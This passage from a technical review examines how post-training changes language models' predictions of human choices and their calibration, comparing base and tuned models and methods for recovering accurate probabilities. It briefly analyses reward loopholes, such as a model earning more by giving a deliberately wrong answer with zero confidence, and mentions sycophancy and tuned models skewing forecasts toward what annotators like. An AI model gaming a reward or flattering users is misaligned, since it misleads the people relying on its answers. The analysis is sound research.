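| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the first four rows, and post-trained models won the other 22. The paper's breakdown by model family doesn't match these totals, because it lists 33 wins for post-trained models in just seven families. This discrepancy is small compared with the base models' lead.

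Prompt format doesn't explain the base models' lead either. In the main comparison, base models received plain text and post-trained models received their chat format. Base models still won five times as often as post-trained models when both received plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the chat format, which the base models had never trained on. Changing the instructions made little difference. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten wordings, and 105 of 108 when the prompt asked what a human would do.

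The lead was also greater among larger models. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. Limited capacity, which Li and colleagues blamed for the loss in text prediction, is therefore a less likely explanation here.

### What people do and what people endorse

The last two rows of the table show the opposite result. Post-trained models won 4.1 times as often as base models at predicting people's choices in games from a set of 2,416 that were played only once. They also won 2.2 times as often on 1,001 choices between lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 against an 80% chance of $7.

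Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-trained models predict behaviour that people endorse, while base models predict what people actually do. Endorsed and actual behaviour coincide in simple choices. In longer games, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, and annotators are unlikely to reward a model for doing so.

The tilted distribution shows how this could work. Suppose 60% of players retaliate after a betrayal, and a base model predicts this correctly. If forgiveness has a reward of 1, retaliation has a reward of 0, and β is 1, the tilt lowers the predicted rate of retaliation to 36%, an error of 24 percentage points. In a situation where 90% of players forgive, the same tilt raises the predicted rate of forgiveness to 96%, an error of 6 points. The forecast is much further off in the first case, where most players do what annotators dislike.

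But tilting an accurate forecast can't improve it, so the formula alone doesn't explain why post-trained models predicted the simple choices better. The base models may have underestimated how often people make the endorsed choice. If a base model gave forgiveness a probability of 0.70 when the true rate was 0.90, the tilt would bring its forecast to 0.86. Alternatively, post-training may have taught the models something else, such as how to read a table of payoffs.

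Shapira and colleagues describe the behaviour that annotators endorse as cooperative and fair, but they measured closeness to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In the one-shot games, post-trained models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which annotators are unlikely to consider fair. The result may therefore reflect knowledge of textbook game theory more than a preference for cooperative and fair behaviour.

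Post-trained models might also be worse at learning from a game's history. If a player has rejected three low offers, a model trained only to continue text should predict that the player will reject a fourth. A post-trained model may rely more on the choice it would make itself. This explanation would also fit the Psych-201 results, because each prediction there follows a record of the same person's earlier responses.

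The results for individual rounds are consistent with either explanation. Post-trained models won more comparisons in the first round of bargaining (61 to 32), negotiation (39 to 33) and buying (30 to 23). From the second round onwards, base models won in the same games by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. The first-round leads in negotiation and buying could be chance. Still, the reversal occurs within the same games and set of players, so it doesn't depend on comparing different experiments. Shapira and colleagues leave open which aspect of a long game gives base models their advantage.

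### Consensus and disagreement

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can predict how a group's answers divide among the options. It combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and risky choices. A score of 100 means the model's distribution matches the group's, and 0 means it does no better than giving every option the same probability. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

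Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, post-trained versions generally scored higher than their base models. Post-training raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 13.3 to 27.6, for example. Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training added up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The gain shrank steadily as answers became more divided, and post-training lowered scores on the most divided questions. The gain became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means all options are equally popular. For a question with two options, this is a split of about 76 to 24.

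Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. They estimate that post-training directly adds 6.5 points, probably because the model follows instructions better, and subtracts 1.7 points by narrowing the model's predicted distributions.

Part of the pattern could arise even if base models' predictions contained no information about disagreement. Suppose one model always predicts a 50–50 split and another always predicts 75–25 in favour of the more popular answer. The errors below are total variation distances, which for two options equal the difference between the predicted and actual share of either one.

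| Actual split | Error of the 50–50 model | Error of the 75–25 model |
|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 55–45 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The 50–50 model scores best on the divided question even though it uses no information about it. The best base model scored only 15.9, so base models' predictions were on average not much better than equal probabilities. Some of their advantage on divided questions may therefore come from spreading probability almost evenly across the answers.

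Hu and colleagues also got predictions from base and post-trained models in different ways. For base models, they used the probabilities of the answer letters. They had post-trained models state percentages, such as 30% for option A and 70% for option B, because for these models stated percentages were consistently more accurate than letter probabilities. This is reasonable for finding the best simulator, but the comparison then changes both the model and the question.

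### Facts about populations

The November 2025 benchmark *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* tests more directly whether post-training erases information about people from a model. It uses ten sources of US statistics on topics such as income, health and crime. The researchers asked for the same information in two ways. For example, they could ask whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana and read the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", or ask for the probability that a 16-year-old has used it and offer ranges such as 0–5%.

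Five of the models had a base version for comparison. On 94 questions about groups that shared two to five characteristics, instruction tuning improved some results and worsened others, with no substantial difference overall. Binz and colleagues, by contrast, found a general loss.

However, the models may have had little accuracy to lose. On these questions, the best score was 17 out of 100 when the researchers read the probabilities the models assigned to the answers, and 33 when they asked the models to state a probability. On a subset of the questions, someone who knew only the overall rate of each outcome, not how it varied between groups, would have scored 46, and even GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did no better.

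The two ways of asking give different results, possibly because a model that answers "no" about a 16-year-old is giving the most likely answer for one person instead of estimating how many people would say yes.

### Emulating and estimating

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tasks. A model emulates a population by answering many times as an individual member of it, and estimates the population's answers by stating what percentage of people would choose each option.

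They used 59 questions on economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey, each with four possible answers. For emulation, each model gave 100 free-form replies per question, and another model matched them to the survey's options. That model agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample. The experimenters repeated both tasks for the general population and for six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. The table gives the average total variation distance from the survey results, so lower is better.

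| | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made emulation much worse in every pair but improved estimation in two of the three. The post-trained Qwen model's estimates were less than half as far from the survey results as its simulated answers were. It could describe a spread of opinion that it failed to reproduce, even though the experimenters raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

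The base models weren't especially good emulators either. Their error was about the same as the 0.271 that would result from giving all four options equal probability. They did clearly better than this uniform guess on a second measure, which penalizes near misses on an ordered scale less than distant ones.

Post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70% of it. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant who is playing a Democrat or a Protestant, and that this extra layer makes the answers stereotyped. They acknowledge that post-training may have exaggerated the differences simply by making the answers less varied.

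Sharpening alone could produce such an exaggeration, without any assistant playing a role. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, a difference of 20 points. Raising the probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescaling, as in the section on calibration, changes these figures to 73% and 27%, which increases the difference to 47 points, more than twice its real size.

### Too little variety in current models

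*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lack of variety in recent commercial models. It tested 20 models on 12 tasks, including predicting moves in economic games and answers to personality questionnaires. Claude Opus 4.6 came third at predicting individuals but ninth at reproducing the distribution of a population's answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth and eleventh, respectively. For six leading general-purpose models, the standard deviation of the predictions was between 53% and 70% of that of the human responses. For Centaur, a model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, it was 93%.

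These figures don't show that the general-purpose models underestimate how much people differ. In eight of the nine tasks behind the figures, a model predicts each person's response from information about that person. If this information accounts for a quarter of the variance between people, the best single guesses will have half the standard deviation of the actual responses. Even an ideal forecaster giving one answer per person would therefore look too uniform. Huang and colleagues didn't compare base and post-trained versions of the same models, so their results can't show what post-training contributed.

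### Lost knowledge or missing samples

Post-trained models seem to keep much of their base models' information about how a population answers opinion surveys. They can state it as percentages, but it is missing from the distribution of answers they give when asked to play one person after another. A single network can therefore represent how other people would answer and still strongly prefer certain answers itself, provided that the prompt makes clear which of the two it should produce.

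The evidence on individual decisions is less clear. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, asking what a human would do didn't restore post-trained models' accuracy in bargaining and negotiation. But the experiment used the probability the models gave to the next move, not an estimate in percentages, and Binz and colleagues also used the probabilities of responses. A post-trained model that puts nearly all its probability on "seaplane" being a word might still estimate correctly that 5% of participants will reject it.

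One could test this by stopping each transcript just before a decision and asking the post-trained model what percentage of people in that position would make each choice. None of these studies compared the accuracy of such estimates with that of the base model's probabilities. If the two were equally accurate, the model would have kept the knowledge through post-training. If the estimates were much worse, that would suggest the model had lost the knowledge or could no longer apply it to a long history.

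### Which part of post-training

The models in most of these studies' pairs differ by all of post-training, not just preference fine-tuning. Shapira and colleagues use "aligned" for any model optimised beyond predicting the next token, typically by supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF or DPO. The pairs in Psych-201 differ by instruction tuning, reasoning training or training on images. Grief-Albert and colleagues say it is still unclear where in post-training the loss of variety occurs.

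Preferences may not cause all of the loss in predictive performance. Stage-by-stage comparisons of Olmo models showed that supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's answers before it sees any preference data. In Psych-201, reasoning models, whose training emphasises correct answers, lost slightly more than instruction-tuned models. Models trained on images also showed a small loss, although these models have often had instruction tuning as well.

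Nakkiran and colleagues compared calibration across training stages, and a similar comparison should be feasible for predicting human decisions. Running the successive versions of Olmo 3 on Psych-201 would show how much of the loss appears at the preference step. Asking each version for percentages too would show whether that step changes what the model can estimate about people or only the answers it gives in their place.

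## Keeping belief and preference apart, 2023 to 2026

Preference fine-tuning can distort a model's probabilities, so a developer who wants both a helpful assistant and accurate probabilities has to avoid or correct the distortion. The developer can take probabilities from the base model, teach the tuned model to state its confidence in words, correct the tuned model's probabilities afterwards, or fine-tune for prediction alone.

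### A second model for the beliefs

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model to calibrate the tuned one. The method finds the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities for multiple-choice options closest to the base model's. It requires questions but not their correct answers, because the base model serves as the standard.

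Fitting the tuned model's temperature to match the base model's probabilities on every question makes the tuned model underconfident. Suppose the base model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4, while the tuned model favours B. No temperature can lower the tuned model's probability for B below 0.5, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which gives each option 0.5. But if the tuned model is right on 80% of such questions, 50% confidence is far too low. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer.

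They also claim that an infinite temperature is best whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. This is true for two options but not always for three. In the laptop example at β = 0.5, the base model gives the programs answer a probability of 0.30, which is less than a third, but the best temperature is about 4. They are still right that disagreements can push the temperature too high.

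On MMLU, the method reduced the expected calibration error of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.8% for a temperature fitted to correct answers. The tuned model and the base model don't have to be related. With Gemma's base model as the standard, GPT-4o's calibration error on medical questions fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (January 2026) presents a method that also learns from disagreements between the pre-trained and post-trained models. The researchers read off the answer each layer of a network would give if it were the last. When the models' final answers differ, their predictions diverge sharply at one of the middle layers. For these questions, the method mostly compares how each model's commitment to its answer develops from that layer onwards, rather than their final probabilities.

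| ECE of the tuned model | Uncorrected | Fitted on agreements only | Fitted on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8% | 16.8% | 5.2% |

Both methods take little computation to use, because the developer needs the base model only while fitting the temperature. But no temperature can undo a change in the order of the answers, such as the one in the laptop example. To recover the original order, the developer has to run the base model on that particular question. A developer who keeps both models can also recover the reward by comparing them.

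*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* proposes tandem models for simulating people in conversation. For each reply, the base model writes several candidates, and the tuned model picks the most suitable one without rewriting it. Base models sound more like people than tuned models do, but they sometimes go off topic or lose track of what the simulated person wants.

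Tuned models have the opposite problem. In a travel-planning task, the researchers gave the simulated traveller a list of private wishes, including outdoor seating. When the other speaker first asked how the traveller was, a human participant and the base model both just said they were fine. The tuned model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

On three collections of conversations, the tandem's replies were about as close to human replies as the base models' were, while the tuned models' replies were substantially further away. The researchers also measured how much each system diverged from human conversations in the order in which speakers request, give and confirm information when booking services. Over three turns, the divergence was 0.28 for the tandem, about 0.33 for base models and 0.32 to 0.39 for tuned models.

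Choosing among candidates also expresses a preference, but it can shift the probabilities only so far. If the base model writes eight candidates, no reply can be more than eight times as likely as it was under the base model, because it must be among the eight for the tuned model to choose it. The drawback is the extra computation, since two models have to run and most of the replies are discarded. The pair also inherits the base model's faults as a simulator. For example, base models make typical human mistakes less often than people do, which matters when simulating a struggling student.

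### Confidence in words

The other approaches need only one model. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked RLHF-tuned models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, to state their confidence. On three sets of questions, the stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error. The models therefore still had information about their reliability that their token probabilities didn't show.

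RLHF doesn't specifically reward accurate percentages, however, so good calibration in words is partly luck. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for it directly. Their model answers a question and then states a confidence, and a proper scoring rule determines part of its reward. The rule they use is squared error, also called the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the average penalty is

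p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can't reduce the first term by changing q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. If the true chance is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.27 for stating 0.95.

If the penalty were the only training signal, a model could avoid it by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues therefore add a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A model that states its true chance p of being right then receives p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. This average is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right, so the reward favors both accuracy and honest confidence.

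Some proper scoring rules don't work here. The table gives the average reward for each answer to the laptop question, assuming the model states its true chance of being right.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Reward with squared error | Reward with logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Programs | 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Virus | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| A deliberately wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

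With the logarithmic score, the deliberately wrong answer earns the most because the expected penalty for uncertainty outweighs the reward for being right. Damani and colleagues prove that squared error avoids this problem and that other bounded proper scoring rules can be adjusted to avoid it too.

A model trained this way should always answer "disk" and add that it is 60% confident, so the stated percentage expresses its belief, rather than its token probabilities. The percentage contains less information than the base model's distribution, since it doesn't show how the other 40% divides between programs and a virus.

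The main experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that a good model would often be uncertain. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the squared-error term and also tested it on six other sets of questions.

| | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on other tests |
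|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Trained for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Trained with squared error as well | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The base model's stated confidence was very inaccurate, even though base models' token probabilities are usually well calibrated. Models evidently have to learn to put their uncertainty into words. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty first only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. But an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still high, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in contradictory answers.

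Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they applied this method to mathematics. They argue that the training signals interfere when a single reward covers both correctness and confidence. In their own 2026 method, the model writes a solution, then a special marker, then its confidence. The reward for correctness adjusts only the probabilities of tokens before the marker, and the reward for confidence adjusts only those after it.

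They trained Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over five sets of mathematics problems. Their method reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for Damani and colleagues' method, so most of the gain was in accuracy. Without the separation, their method's accuracy dropped to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

However, their reward for confidence isn't a proper scoring rule. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which blends the result of the current attempt with the success rate of a group of attempts. If 70% of attempts succeed and the two are weighted equally, the target is 0.85 for a correct attempt and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its attempts are correct then gets an average penalty of 0.21 for stating 0.7 but only 0.15 for stating 0.85, so the reward encourages overconfidence. Squaring the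 difference would fix this, because the model would then do best by stating the average target, 0.7.

All of these rewards require answers that someone can check, so they can repair training on mathematics or trivia more easily than they can repair preference fine-tuning. If annotators prefer one condolence letter to another, there is still no correct letter to check a confidence score against. But a letter may contain factual claims, and a developer could score the model's confidence in those separately.

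van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, try to do without correct answers. A frozen model writes ten solutions to each problem, and the method ranks them by how strongly the model favours the tokens of its final answer over the alternatives. This ranking then replaces human preferences in ordinary fine-tuning. With PPO, the ECE of Gemma 2 2B fell from 16.1% to 5.1% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but rose slightly on GSM8K, from 12.2% to 12.5%. With DPO it got worse on both. These mixed results aren't surprising, because the method never checks an answer and will reward a confident mistake.

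### Correcting the output afterwards

Rescaling leaves the model unchanged and corrects its confidence with a simple formula, usually fitted to questions with known answers. Examples include temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that turns each confidence into an estimated chance of being right.

No such formula can restore a distinction that has disappeared from the model's confidence. Suppose a base model is 60% confident on hard questions and 90% confident on easy ones, and its answers are right at those rates. Fine-tuning then raises its confidence to 100% on both without changing its accuracy. If the two kinds are equally common, rescaling will turn every 100% into 75%. This brings the ECE to zero, but the confidence no longer shows which questions are hard. The average squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.17 for the base model.

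In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) found a similar loss in models that rate texts for qualities such as politeness and formality. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of one small DeepSeek model's stated confidence from 0.39 to 0.03. But Platt scaling and most of the other methods tended to give every rating a confidence close to the overall success rate. Wang and colleagues prefer temperature scaling because it keeps more variation in confidence.

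The paper's results don't support preferring temperature scaling. For the same model, the average squared error was 0.157 after Platt scaling and 0.250 after temperature scaling, which is no better than always giving 50% confidence. The variation in confidence that temperature scaling preserved was therefore not very informative. If a model's confidence predicts little about whether it is right, the corrected confidence should be close to the model's overall success rate.

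Relying on a model's confidence can make results worse when that confidence is uninformative. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate sentences from the minutes of the US central bank, then estimated how strongly changes in consumer prices were associated with the bank's policy stance. The estimate was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's. Keeping only the ratings in which the model was most confident lowered it further, to 0.026.

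Adjusting the probabilities of particular answers can sometimes undo a preference. In the example of the two patients, dividing the odds of "harmless" by 2.72 would remove the optimism from both forecasts, because the preference favours the same answer equally strongly for both patients. A sycophantic model favours whatever the user believes, so the correction would have to change from one user to the next. The method Sahoo used on a model trained to be sycophantic adjusts the probabilities of the letters A to D, so it couldn't have learned such a correction.

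### Fine-tuning for prediction

Post-training doesn't have to make prediction worse. In 2025, Binz and colleagues built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on people's choices in psychology experiments. It predicted people better than its base model did on held-out tasks, with a Cohen's d of 0.28, whereas instruction tuning in Psych-201 worsened prediction by an average of 0.11. Centaur's training still minimises surprise, so predicting better choices than people actually make would increase its loss.

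*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) repeated the training with 14 smaller base models, using the same 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. Training raised the typical probability that Qwen3-0.6B gave to a participant's actual choice from 48% to 59%. Replacing the details of the stimuli and feedback with placeholders removed about three quarters of what the models had learned, so they weren't just continuing patterns in each person's earlier choices.

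The improvement didn't transfer reliably to new kinds of experiment. All 14 fine-tuned models beat Qwen3-14B, the best base model in the study, on new participants in experiments they had been trained on. Only three beat it on 18 experiments outside the training data. This is a demanding comparison, since most of the 14 are much smaller than Qwen3-14B. Still, a model fine-tuned for prediction isn't an assistant, and it may predict well only in situations like those it was trained on.

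Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more general predictor in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. One part would develop theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with calibrated probabilities. This was a design for future research, so it provides no evidence about how well such a system would work. The preferences needed to act on its answers would also have to come from people or from another program.

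### One model with two kinds of context

The strongest argument for a single model is that its probabilities depend on the context, so a developer could train it to treat one marker as a request for a forecast and another as a request for a reply. The laptop example shows what an ideal version would do.

| | Disk | Programs | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the forecast marker | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
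| After the reply marker | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| With no marker, if both are equally likely | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The model could then recommend closing some programs and still estimate, when asked, that the disk is failing in 60% of such cases. Ma and colleagues' model already works similarly. It is trained to solve the problem in the tokens before its marker and to predict success in the tokens after it.

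Storing both in one model may have an advantage. Damani and colleagues compared their method with a second full-sized model trained only to judge the first model's answers. On unfamiliar tasks, the single model was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21, compared with 0.24 for the best version of the separate judge. They suggest that a model may judge an answer better if it can use the internal representations that produced it.

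A single joint distribution over markers and text can contain both rows of the table, but it gives two conditional distributions for the same laptop, and these disagree about the most likely answer. The marker selects one of them, just as an active inference program looks up either its predictions or its separately stored preferences. The model therefore fits the weak form of the claim that preferences are priors, even though it has only one set of weights. Removing the marker gives the last row, which is neither a good forecast nor the reply that annotators prefer.

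The main practical doubt is whether training on preferences distorts the forecasts when both depend on the same weights. Ma and colleagues apply the two rewards to different tokens, but both rewards still change the same network. Asking for a forecast in the prompt isn't always enough to keep preferences out either. When Shapira and colleagues asked post-trained models what a human would do in bargaining and negotiation, the base models still predicted people better. The post-trained models had no special training to treat that request as a forecast, so the result doesn't rule out that a model could be trained to respond reliably to a marker for forecasts.

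The forecasts would also need their own reward. If annotators rate them and prefer to read that a lump is probably harmless, the forecast marker will produce another answer that annotators favour. Scoring forecasts against real outcomes avoids this, but it works only for questions whose outcomes become known.

Researchers could test directly for leakage by training two copies of a model on the same scored forecasts but with opposite preferences for replies, so that one learns to reassure and the other to warn. If the two copies' forecasts on new questions matched, the marker would be keeping belief and preference apart. If the reassuring copy gave good outcomes higher probabilities than the other copy did, preferences would be affecting forecasts despite the marker.
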